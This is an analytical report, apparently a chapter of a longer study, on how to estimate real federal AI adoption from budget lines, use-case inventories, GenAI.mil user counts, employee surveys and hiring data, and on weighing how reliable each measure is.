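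Even a full appropriation would be weak evidence of use in fiscal 2027. Officials would first have to choose sites, buy chips and secure enough electricity, and staff might not notice any change for years. The request suggests that demand for secure computing power already exceeds supply, since the Pentagon can't run classified work in ordinary commercial data centers. But officials asking for $30 billion have a reason to stress the shortage.

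The fiscal 2027 request for the Maven Smart System is much smaller and more informative. The Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion to expand access to the system, which is more in one year than the roughly $1.3 billion ceiling that was supposed to last through 2029. CSIS's $2.3 billion figure also includes the Joint Fires Network, a related battle management platform. The two amounts probably overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. Because every combatant command was already using Maven, the request is fairly good evidence that officials expected use to grow. The same request for a system with no users would be much weaker evidence.

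### Budget lines in civil agencies

The closest thing civil agencies have to a program of record is a major IT investment, a project large or important enough that the agency must report on it separately to the White House budget office. The public Federal IT Dashboard lists these investments with their costs, schedules and a risk rating from the agency's chief information officer.

The most useful detail is the split between development and operations spending. Suppose the Permits Office reports $4 million for its chatbot in the first year, all for development. Two years later it reports $1 million for development and $5 million for operations. The office is now paying mainly to keep the chatbot running, which suggests that staff use it. This shift is more important than the 50% rise in total spending.

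Many AI tools never get their own budget line. For example, an agency can pay for a chatbot from its general office software budget. The dashboard is therefore more useful for large custom systems, such as software that processes benefit claims, than for general chatbots.

A program can also keep its own budget line while its rollout is slow. VA's health record system has its own account in the appropriations acts, and Congress kept funding it after the 2023 halt in rollouts. A reader could correctly infer from the account that the project would survive, but not how slowly the system would reach hospitals.

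Agencies can also apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to pay for IT upgrades outside the normal budget cycle. The fund is one way for civilian agencies to avoid the long wait for money that ends many defense prototypes. A board of government technology officials reviews proposals and releases money in stages as projects meet milestones. In 2024 the board invited proposals for AI projects.

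Later payments from the fund are better evidence than the award announcement, because the board releases them only after seeing some progress. They still reflect delivery more than use, since a team can finish a tool on time that few colleagues want. The number of new awards is a poor measure of demand, because the fund's original authority to start projects ran only until December 2025, and a drop after that could have nothing to do with what agencies wanted.

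### How long a system is likely to last

Being a program of record is decent evidence that an AI system is in use, but not being one is almost no evidence that it isn't. Suppose that 20 of every 100 defense AI systems in use are programs of record, compared with 5 of every 100 that aren't in use. If a system had a 20 percent chance of being in use, learning that it is a program of record would raise that chance to 50 percent, while learning that it isn't one would lower it only to about 17 percent. In the earlier example, a confirmed lack of security approval cut the chance to about 4 percent.

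Some programs of record have no users yet because they are still in development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found programs spending development time on immature technology even when they used a purchasing route meant to be fast. The type of funding helps distinguish programs still in development from those in routine use.

Some programs of record keep their funding even though their users would prefer something else. The Army's Distributed Common Ground System, a program of record for analyzing intelligence, frustrated many soldiers in Afghanistan. Some units asked for Palantir's software instead, but the Army kept funding its own system for years. In 2016 Palantir won a lawsuit over the Army's failure to consider commercial products properly, and in 2019 the Army chose the company to supply part of the program. For most of that time, the budget line was a good guide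 to the Army's future spending but not to which software soldiers wanted to use.

Program-of-record status is most useful for predicting whether a system will last. It gives the system a regular place in the budget, and to cut it, officials have to take money from an existing office and defend the decision to Congress. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that the status puts the Maven Smart System in "as permanent a position as a program can get" within the department.

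Becoming a program of record doesn't guarantee that a system will last. The Army canceled a new scout helicopter in 2024 after spending about $2 billion on it. But the helicopter was still in development, while the Maven Smart System has users in every combatant command who would object to losing it. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that making Palantir's software the military's main command-and-control platform would lock it in for a decade.

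## Agency inventories of AI use cases

Civil agencies rarely give an AI tool its own budget line, but many tools without one appear in the yearly AI use case inventories, which cover more systems than any other public record. Most claims about how fast federal AI use is growing are based on the total number of entries, which is the least reliable part of the inventories.

### What agencies must report

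The first Trump administration ordered the inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote them into law two years later. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the current rules. Each agency must list its AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and post a public version on its website.

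A use case is a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work, so one product can appear in many entries. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counted 102 entries that relied on a version of Microsoft's Copilot.

Each entry has one of four stages, which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines.

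| Stage | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | The agency is developing or buying the AI | Whether it will ever run |
| Pilot | The agency is running a limited test | How many people take part |
| Deployed | The AI is "actively authorized or utilized" | Whether anyone uses it |
| Retired | The agency listed it the year before and has since stopped | Whether it was ever in routine use |

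The "or" in the definition of deployment means an agency can list a tool as deployed once officials have authorized it, even if no employee has opened it.

The form also has fields for the start date, the vendor's name and whether the use has an ATO, so a reader can sometimes find an approval that appears in no other public source. It has no fields for how many people use the tool or what it costs.

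Agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial AI together in a short list, including drafting documents, summarizing reports and writing code. The Permits Office from the earlier examples would list its chatbot there for tidying up emails, which 1,500 people use it for every week. It would write a separate entry for the team of 40 that uses the chatbot to check applications. In the real lists, too, a chatbot that an agency has given to 10,000 or more employees may take up a single line.

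### What the lists leave out

The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish inventories, and other agencies leave out AI in national security systems. Most basic and applied research is also exempt, but an agency must list research that aims to produce a tool for the agency's own use, already influences decisions about individuals, or has an agreement to move into operations. The inventories also omit AI that the Department of Government Efficiency introduced, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

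A public inventory can omit many of an agency's AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of AI at the IRS, found that the agency had 49 entries in the Treasury's December 2024 inventory but 107 on its internal list. By June 2025 the internal list had 126 active entries, 65 of which were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research.

Even the IRS's internal list left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities, because IRS officials didn't know the service included AI. Criminal investigators had also left out several tools for gathering information online. The agency hadn't searched its existing contracts for AI, so the list may be missing other uses.

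Agencies can also list projects years after they begin. IRS staff started work in November 2022 on a system to spot employees who might be insider threats, but didn't add it to the internal list until June 2025. Another 43 uses dated from before August 2022, when the agency published its first inventory, but staff added them only in 2023 or later. An analyst who dated each project from its first appearance would overestimate how many began in later years, because some were older projects that officials had only just found.

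The Small Business Administration didn't publish an inventory until March 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate report on small-business programs, found that the agency had several AI uses before 2025 and that its officials couldn't explain why it had never listed them.

In September the agency's inspector general pointed out that its first list omitted a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, connects the pilot to a $300,000 Palantir contract from January, whose description in federal records included the words "Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp". If they are the same project, a search of spending records would have found the pilot even though the inventory left it out.

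Early inventories were less reliable than later ones. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) audited major civil agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022, in which 20 agencies listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information for every entry. Some of the others left out a project's stage, and two listed things they later decided weren't AI. Agencies reported only about 200 of the uses as current, so quoting the total as the number of AI systems in use would have overstated that number about sixfold.

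### Why 2025 growth is both 70 percent and 105 percent

The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives the increase over 2024 as nearly 70 percent, while Government Executive gives it as 105 percent. Both use the same 2025 figure but different totals for 2024.

| Inventory | Entries | Agencies with entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 700 | 21 |
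| 2024, early count | 1,757 | 37 |
| 2024, later count | 2,133 | 41 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 |

Agencies had to send OMB their 2024 lists by December 16, but OMB kept adding entries after that. In mid-January 2025, Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, summarized more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. This is almost certainly the same count as the 1,757 that Government Executive used. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 2,133 uses by January 23. The later count is the better baseline for comparison with 2025, because OMB was also still updating the 2025 list well after the agencies' deadline.

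The number of agencies also varies by source, with Brookings counting 41 for 2025 and Government Executive counting 56. Agencies that don't use AI must notify OMB and post a statement saying so, and others may have reported only common commercial tools. Those two groups probably account for the extra 15.

The later 2024 count also included 41 agencies, but not the same 41. Brookings found that nine agencies listed uses for the first time in 2025, so about nine others must have dropped out. One was presumably the US Agency for International Development, which had 137 entries in 2024 before the administration closed it in 2025.

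The 2023 baseline is even weaker. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that the same 11 agencies listed 571 entries in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, an increase of 94 percent. The government-wide total tripled over the same period, which implies that the other agencies together went from very roughly 130 entries to about 1,000. That increase is hard to explain without a large change in reporting.

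The Justice Department accounts for some of that jump. Its *AI Inventory* lists 241 uses for 2024, up 1,507 percent from 15 the year before. The department had since collected answers from all 42 of its components. The 2023 version included the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service that can identify faces, but FedScoop reported that the 2024 version had no such entry.

### NASA's 407 extra entries

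NASA listed 18 uses of AI in 2024 and 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and actual use of AI hadn't changed much. NASA had begun to include research and development projects it hadn't reported before, in response to new reporting requirements and feedback on its previous list.

OMB's rules support that explanation. Its description of the 2024 inventory exempts research and development, except for projects that influence decisions about individuals or have an agreement to move into operations. The 2025 guidance adds an exception for research meant to produce AI applications for the agency, which could cover many projects at NASA.

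NASA and the Commerce Department had the most entries of any agencies in GAO's audit of the 2022 inventories. NASA's totals are hard to take literally, because they would mean that it was a leading user of AI in 2022, had almost abandoned it by 2024 and took it up again within a year.

The Energy Department's total has swung for similar reasons. It rose in 2023, after officials clarified what counted as research and development, then fell to 79 in 2024 and jumped to 340 in 2025. The public explanations cover only the 2023 rise, so some of the 2025 increase could be new use.

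Removing both agencies gives a rough idea of how much they affect the government-wide figure.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| Later 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Later count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Later count, without NASA or Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

NASA supplied 28 percent of the new entries. The 51 percent figure is a better estimate of growth than 69 percent, but it still reflects both new projects and better reporting by the other agencies. Five agencies (Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice) account for just over half of the 2025 list, so a change in how a large agency counts its use cases can change the national total again.

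### How many of the entries are in use

Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the 2025 entries with stage information were pilots or hadn't reached deployment. FedScoop reported that about 9 percent of all entries were retired. If the Brookings share applies to the whole list, about a third of the entries were deployed.

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) counts 1,818 uses that agencies had deployed or piloted. Subtracting those and about 325 retired entries from 3,611 leaves roughly 1,470 in pre-deployment. There are then between about 500 and 700 pilots, and between about 1,100 and 1,300 deployed uses. These ranges are wide because some entries have no stage and it isn't clear whether Brookings counted retired entries in its total.

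Agencies went from about 200 uses in production in 2022 to perhaps 1,200 deployed uses in 2025, roughly a sixfold increase, though part of it must come from better reporting. These counts are more useful than the totals, which depend heavily on how many research projects and early plans an agency chooses to include.

Even the count of deployed use cases gives little idea of how much people use them. At the IRS, 13 of the entries on the June 2025 list were chatbots and voice bots that answer taxpayers' questions. Taxpayers started more than 5 million sessions with them during the 2024 filing season and almost 25 million a year later, an increase that a count of entries would not show.

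Stage labels can also lag behind real use. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) moved a translation tool for immigration interviews from pre-deployment to deployed in July 2026 and gave its start date as June 2025, so the public list had been wrong for months. The Coast Guard had listed a camera system for finding people in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024.

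An inventory entry marked as deployed is fairly good evidence that a system is in use. Suppose that agencies list as deployed 60 of every 100 systems in use and 15 of every 100 that aren't. For a system with a 20 percent chance of being in use, finding such an entry would raise the chance to 50 percent, and finding none would lower it to about 11 percent. A missing entry is a reason to lower the estimate only if the agency has to publish an inventory and the rules cover that use.

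### Following entries from year to year

An analyst has to follow individual entries to distinguish a government that deploys its pilots from one that keeps starting new ones, because totals don't show the difference. Suppose an agency lists 100 pilots in one year. A year later, 30 are deployed, 45 are still pilots, 15 are retired and 10 have disappeared from the list. Between 30 and 40 percent of the pilots reached deployment, depending on how many of the 10 missing ones are in use under other names. The agency might also have added 80 new pilots, which would keep its total high whatever happened to the first 100.

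Matching entries from one year to the next is difficult. Each entry should have a permanent identifier, but some agencies don't assign them, and OMB left them out of the combined lists for 2023 and 2024. Brookings therefore matched entries by agency and name, and found more than 1,000 that appeared in both 2024 and 2025, about half of the 2024 list. The other half includes renamed and merged entries as well as abandoned projects, so a missing entry doesn't always mean that a project failed.

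Retirements are easier to count because, under OMB's rules, an agency marks a use as retired in the first inventory after the use ends and can leave it out of later ones. The roughly 325 retired entries in the 2025 inventory should therefore all have appeared in the 2024 inventory. If they did, agencies retired about 15 percent of their 2024 entries within a year.

That figure is a reasonable starting estimate for how often projects end, but it includes some projects that were never in use, such as a coding tool that Customs and Border Protection dropped before deployment. It also leaves out uses that disappear from the lists without a retirement notice. In July 2026, DHS deleted its entry for AskTSA, which had been helping staff answer travelers' questions since December 2024, without explanation. Forecasters need to save copies of the lists, because agencies can replace the public version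 at any time.

Retirements are most informative when the system has a long history. In the same update, DHS retired the "Hurricane Score", which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) first deployed in February 2019 to rate how likely people were to evade detection while their cases were pending. Ending a tool after seven years changes how an agency works. ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool that it had first deployed only in January 2026, which looks more like a failed trial, even though the tool had been listed as deployed.

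### Labels that changed around a deadline

Agencies must mark a use as high-impact if it meets the definition in Vought's memo, which is that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on someone's rights or safety. For deployed high-impact uses, agencies must test the system beforehand, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and offer a way to appeal, among other safeguards. They had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. Limited pilots are exempt from most of these requirements.

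The 2025 inventory has 445 high-impact uses, or 12 percent of the total. In 2024, under the Biden administration's somewhat broader category of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, there were 351, or 16 percent. Among the entries Brookings matched between the two inventories, agencies kept 175 of the flagged uses in the new category and downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. They moved eight others up. For more than half of the downgrades, the stated reason was that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

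More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had marked these uses as deployed, so an empty field doesn't mean a tool is idle. Some gaps may have closed since Brookings' analysis. VA, which has almost half of all high-impact uses, filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses around the deadline.

The deadline also gave agencies a reason to change their labels. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes several cases:

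- VA moved four high-impact uses from deployed to pre-deployment or retired.
- The Energy Department relabeled two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact.
- The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a system for managing records.
- The State Department retired a high-impact use that it had previously listed as a pilot.

Some of these decisions were probably right, since a general office assistant such as Copilot is an odd fit for a category about rights and safety. But each change also meant that the agency no longer had to meet the full requirements, and the lists rarely give enough detail to show whether it was correcting a mistake or avoiding those requirements.

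The reclassification of ICE's license plate reader is the hardest to accept at face value. DHS had reported that the tool became operational in September 2025. In July 2026, three months after the deadline, the department moved it back to the pilot stage without explanation and deleted the information about its safeguards. A forecaster counting stage changes would record a decline in adoption, but ICE may well have been using the tool as before. The labels have had greater consequences since April 2026, so a move from deployed to pilot is now weaker evidence of falling use than it used to be.

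### The United Kingdom's register

The United Kingdom publishes records of individual algorithmic tools rather than a general list of AI uses. Since February 2024, central government departments have had to publish a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public. By January 2025 the register held only 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

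The UK's National Audit Office had already found much wider use. It surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023, and 32 said they had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes each. Some of those uses were internal and wouldn't need a record, but a register with 33 records for the whole public sector, more than a year after the survey, was clearly missing a lot. A tool's presence in the UK register is decent evidence that a public body is using or testing it, but readers can infer almost nothing about whether a department uses AI from its absence.

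## User counts and staff surveys

Inventory entries and budget lines don't show how many people use a tool. Officials have released user numbers for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, every month or two since it opened. These come closer to measuring use than spending or approvals do. But officials have used the word "user" in several senses, and the number they publish most often can't go down.

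### What counts as a user

The table adds a few invented figures to the Permits Office example, six months after the launch of its chatbot.

| Measure | What it counts | Permits Office |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | People who may log in | 10,000 |
| Cumulative users | People who have used it at least once | 4,000 |
| Weekly active users | People who used it in a given week | 1,500 |
| Daily active users | People who used it on a given day | 500 |
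| Prompts per user | Requests divided by the people who sent them | 4 a day |
| Tasks completed | Pieces of work finished with its help | 200 applications a day |

Agencies tend to publish the cumulative number of people who have used a tool, often labeled "unique users". The software records this figure automatically, and it is larger than any count of active users. If an office's chatbot has had 4,000 users in total and all 1,500 of its weekly users stopped using it, the office could still truthfully report 4,000 users a year later, while a weekly count would drop within days.

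The number of completed tasks would be the most useful measure, but someone has to decide what counts as a completed task. Jacob Glassman, a senior Pentagon research official, said there wouldn't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the time GenAI.mil saves, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. He compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers.

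### GenAI.mil from 1.1 million users to 2 million

GenAI.mil had an unusually forceful launch. On December 9, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emailed the workforce to say that the tool was already on everyone's desktop, and posters went up around the Pentagon, according to an account published by Joint Base San Antonio. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* reported that, within two months, five of the six branches had made it their main AI platform and the Navy had made it mandatory. Glassman said in April that staff were "pressurized to use it". Under that pressure, many people would try a chatbot once whether or not it helped them.

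| Date in 2026 | Figure | What officials said it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million | "Unique users" to date |
| April | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete users" |
| May | 1.3 million | Users, who had sent over 57 million prompts |
| Mid-June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| June 23 | Over 1.6 million | People who "have used" it |
| Early July | Almost 1.7 million | Users |
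| September 22 | 1.7 million | People who "have used" it |
| September 22 | About 500,000 | People using it "pretty much every day" |
| September 24 | Over 2 million | Users in one week |

The mid-June figure does not fit the others. DefenseScoop reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported this as "1.5 million daily users". Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, took the same number to mean everyone who used AI at all, about 43 percent of the workforce. Rogelberg's reading fits the other figures much better. Less than two weeks after Michael spoke, CDAO (2026) announced that over 1.6 million people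 "have used" the platform, so he had probably described the cumulative total as daily use.

The prompt count supports this. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported the May figures on May 22, from a Pentagon post on LinkedIn. The 57 million prompts over the roughly 115 working days between the launch and that date come to about 500,000 per working day. Each daily user sends at least one prompt, so the platform can't have averaged more than about 500,000 daily users over that period. The real average was probably far lower. If each user sent five prompts a day, it was about 100,000.

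An average up to May can't strictly rule out a much higher number in mid-June. But even if daily prompts had climbed steadily from zero at launch, they would have reached only about a million a day by late May. For 1.5 million people to be using it daily three weeks later, prompts would have had to rise another 50%, with each person sending only one a day.

The 57 million prompts average 44 for each of the 1.3 million users, or roughly one every two working days after allowing for people who joined late.

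### Which September figure to believe

In September, James Mazol, a senior research and engineering official, finally separated regular users of GenAI.mil from everyone who had ever logged in, saying that about half a million of the 1.7 million were "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Surveys of American workers make that share look plausible. Gallup asks a random sample of employees how often they use AI in their jobs. The U.S. Census Bureau asked about 11 work tasks, and then about use in the past week (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026).

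| Group | Have used AI at work | Use it daily | Daily users as a share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil, September 2026 | 1.7 million | 500,000 | 29% |
| US employees, Gallup, August 2026 | 53% | 16% | 30% |
| US workers, Census Bureau, March 2026 | 55% | 13% | 24% |

Gallup's first column counts people who use AI at least a few times a year. A forecaster who has only a cumulative count could therefore start by assuming that about a quarter of the people counted use the tool daily, and assume a smaller share if managers pushed everyone to try it.

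Mazol's number is still a rough estimate. He introduced it with "I would say" and described people who "seem to be" using AI nearly every day. If half a million people each sent several prompts a day, the total would be three to five times the platform's daily average up to May. Use may have grown that much over the summer, especially after the platform added ChatGPT at the end of August. If it didn't, "pretty much every day" includes many people who log in two or three times a week. An updated prompt total would help show which explanation is right.

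Two days after Mazol gave a cumulative user count, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher count for a single week from the Pentagon's top AI officer. A weekly count can't exceed a cumulative one, so if both officials were counting the same thing, at least one number was wrong or out of date.

Mazol's total was probably old. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number at the start of July, and it's unlikely that almost nobody new tried the platform in the next 12 weeks, when two more chatbots arrived. But a newer total wouldn't fully explain 2 million users in a week. In the Census survey, 70 percent of people who had used AI at work had done so in the past week. At that rate, 2 million weekly users would imply that about 2.9 million people had ever used GenAI.mil, nearly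 the entire workforce by Mazol's count of 3 million. The new chatbots may have caused a brief surge, or the platform may count someone who tries both Gemini and ChatGPT as two users.

A range of 200,000 to 500,000 daily users seems reasonable for September. The weekly number is much less certain, but applying the Census rate to 1.7 million gives about 1.2 million.

### A starting point with two dates

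Officials often compare these totals with an earlier figure of 80,000 users. Michael said that was the number in December 2025, just before use of GenAI.mil grew rapidly. Mazol gave the same number for January 2025, at the start of the second Trump administration, when staff relied on what he called "homebrew" models. Growth from 80,000 to 1.5 million users took six months if Michael's date is right and about 17 months if Mazol's is.

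The 1,775 percent increase in Rogelberg's headline also compares two different kinds of count. Both officials described the 80,000 as people who were using AI at the time, while the later number includes everyone who had ever opened GenAI.mil. Some of those people weren't new to AI. The Air Force was shutting down NIPRGPT in favor of GenAI.mil, and in June, CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, an AI search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, into GenAI.mil. Anyone who switched from either tool became a new GenAI.mil user while doing much the same work as before.

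### Access to chatbots in civil agencies

No civil agency has a public series of user counts as long as GenAI.mil's. The closest government-wide figure comes from Eric Ueland, the White House budget office's deputy director for management. According to FedScoop, he said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the large agencies had reported deploying a major chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, to at least 10,000 employees each. There are 24 large agencies, so at least 19 of them had reported deploying one, to a total of at least 190,000 employees.

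Ueland's figure measures access, because an agency meets his test as soon as it turns on the accounts. The figure is most useful as a sign that lack of access no longer limits use in most large agencies, so any remaining gap in use there has other causes.

An organization's adoption of AI can differ widely from its workers' use of it, as European data show. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) compares companies' reports of AI use in 2024 with a separate survey of workers. Companies in Slovenia reported about as much AI use as those in Germany and Austria, but Slovenian workers were only about half as likely to say they used generative AI. Some of the companies' AI may have been running in back-office systems that most workers never see.

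### What public employees say

The best recent US figures on public employees' own use of AI come from Gallup, whose random sampling makes its results easier to generalize than those of most AI surveys. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that in the last quarter of 2025, 43 percent of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 28 percent in mid-2024, and 21 percent used it daily or several times a week. Private-sector employees were slightly less likely to use AI at all (41 percent) but more likely to use it frequently (25 percent).

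A headline of "43 percent of public employees use AI" would include about as many occasional users as frequent ones. Managers seem to matter a lot. In public organizations that had adopted AI, 65 percent of employees whose managers actively supported it were frequent users, compared with 37 percent where support was low. Managers may also be more supportive where AI already suits the work, so their support may not explain the whole difference.

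*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher use, even though its survey ran in March 2025, months before Gallup's. The researchers asked 3,362 public employees in ten countries whether they used AI at work or had in the past. Among the 950 Americans, 70 percent had used generative AI.

The 70 percent figure is higher than Gallup's 43 percent partly because it includes people who had stopped using AI. The sample probably explains more of the difference. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people who sign up to take surveys, and didn't weight the answers to match the workforce. About 39 percent of the American respondents worked in education, and only 19 percent worked for the federal government. Gallup's figure is the better estimate of how many public employees use AI, though it covers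 state as well as federal workers.

The academic survey is more useful for comparing answers within the same sample. Among the Americans, 32 percent said their organization had adopted AI, less than half the share who had used generative AI themselves. In the EU countries, 19 percent reported adoption by their organization and 65 percent had used generative AI themselves. Esnaashari and colleagues conclude that workers, not employers, are driving much of the spread. If so, contracts and platform counts will miss some current use.

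Surveys by companies with a stake in the result tend to produce the highest numbers. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, only 18 percent of whom thought governments were using AI effectively. Kelly (2026), in *New Google Public Sector research shows that nearly 90% of federal agencies*, reports that nearly 90 percent of agencies use some AI, based on a survey of 250 federal IT leaders and "influencers". An IT leader can truthfully answer yes if a single team in the agency has a pilot, so this figure is compatible with very little use.

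### The missing federal survey

The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce, ran the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey for more than two decades but canceled the 2025 edition, which would have been a natural place to ask about AI. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, ran a replacement that November and December, and 11,083 federal employees responded. Only about a third said their work units were fully or somewhat prepared to use AI tools, MeriTalk reported. This measures readiness rather than use, since someone in an unprepared unit may still use a chatbot every day.

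In July 2026, OPM announced that it would permanently stop running the official survey and that each agency would conduct its own (Kupor, *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*, 2026). None of the ten questions that every agency must ask mentions AI (OPM, *Employee Survey Playbook*, 2026). Agencies may add their own questions, but different wording would make the answers hard to compare.

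Voluntary surveys can also overstate AI use, because enthusiasts are more likely to reply. If the Permits Office surveyed its 10,000 employees and heard from 1,200 of the 1,500 weekly users and 1,800 of the other 8,500 employees, the results would put weekly use at 40 percent, when it is really 15. Weighting the replies by age or job wouldn't fully fix this, because even among employees of the same age and job, those who use AI would be more likely to reply.

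### Checking answers against logs

People can also misjudge how much they use a tool. Ulloa, Butler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 885 product managers at Microsoft for *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI*. For those who consented, they compared the answers with logs from the company's Copilot assistant. Among those who weren't managing other people, 62 percent said they used generative AI daily or almost daily. The correlation between how often people said they used AI and how many queries they sent was 0.37, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

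Self-reports are informative, but they are a poor guide to any one person's use. The study probably overstates the error somewhat, because the question covered all generative AI tools while the logs covered only Copilot. The participants also work for a company that sells AI and encourages staff to use it, which gave them a reason to overstate their use. Pentagon employees whom the defense secretary has emailed may feel the same pressure.

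The UK's Department for Business and Trade collected both kinds of evidence in a trial of Copilot with 1,000 staff in late 2024. About 70 percent had volunteered, according to the department's *DBT Microsoft 365 Copilot evaluation*. Microsoft's logs showed an average of 1.14 actions per person a day, and 32 percent filled in the diaries that the department relied on for its main findings, as Civil Service World's *Copilot* reported. Some diaries suggested that Copilot saved time on data analysis in Excel, but when the department observed people doing such tasks, those with Copilot took longer and were less accurate, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

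An Australian government trial of Copilot in the first half of 2024 relied entirely on self-assessment. Two thirds of participants still said they used it a few times a week or less, according to iTnews' *Gov Copilot trial unsettled by usage metrics and unmet expectations*. Such answers are more believable than glowing ones because people usually exaggerate in the other direction.

### Drafting memos and running missions

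Public employees mostly use generative AI for office work. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, more than 70 percent of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to read or edit documents and to write reports. Users in every profession used it least for work directly with the public. The British trial found a similar pattern, with meeting summaries the most common use and emails the second most common.

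The Pentagon has said little about what people do on GenAI.mil, but the examples officials choose are mostly clerical. Michael mentioned job descriptions and a yearly report to Congress, which he said AI could draft in five hours instead of 200. He said he was talking about "the average employee", not "the warfighters in Central Command".

Staff can set up agents on the platform for particular tasks, and these could eventually take on more work. In April, Glassman said staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks. By late May the platform had recorded about 870,000 agent sessions, an average of fewer than nine per agent, so people probably tried many of them a few times and then stopped. A few agents could still be doing important work every day without it showing in either total.

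The Maven Smart System has far fewer users, but they do more consequential work with it. Harper reported that Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by late September. Mazol attributed the growth to the war with Iran, which began between those dates. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said at the same event that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

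Stanley's number is closer to a count of completed tasks than anything officials have released about GenAI.mil, but it's still unclear how much of the work Maven did. Michael had said in June that specialists drew up target lists "independent of AI" and that AI could help them decide when to strike.

Maven's user count is also ambiguous. Mazol didn't say whether the 100,000 were active users or account holders, and he described commands rushing to "sign up". The Marine Corps' wider licensing, which began in October, will add accounts even in units that rarely open the software. Maven's growth is more convincing than GenAI.mil's because it coincided with a war in which commanders had an urgent use for the system, and because Stanley could point to something commanders did with it.

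## Hiring, training and staff cuts

An agency that relies on AI should eventually change whom it hires, what it teaches its staff and which jobs it keeps. Those changes take longer and cost more than opening chatbot accounts, so in principle they are better evidence that AI has become part of the agency's work. But federal AI hiring fell while reported AI use rose, and the best-documented staff cuts that officials have linked to AI began before the AI was in place.

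| Signal | What it would show if it worked | What else can produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring AI specialists | The agency builds or maintains its own systems | A government-wide hiring drive |
| Training ordinary users | Managers expect staff to use the tool at work | A course that people click through |
| New job categories or units | Officials expect to need the skill for years | A renamed office |
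| Cutting jobs that AI is said to do | AI has taken over the work | Budget cuts that officials later justify with AI |

### Fewer job listings, more reported use

Brookings found more than 56,000 federal listings for technical jobs since 2016. Just over 1,600 of them, or a little under 3 percent, mention AI.

| Period | Listings that mention AI |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 0 |
| 2021 | 184 |
| 2024 | 318, about 8% of technical listings |
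| Start of 2025 to the April 2026 report | 160, full-time jobs only |

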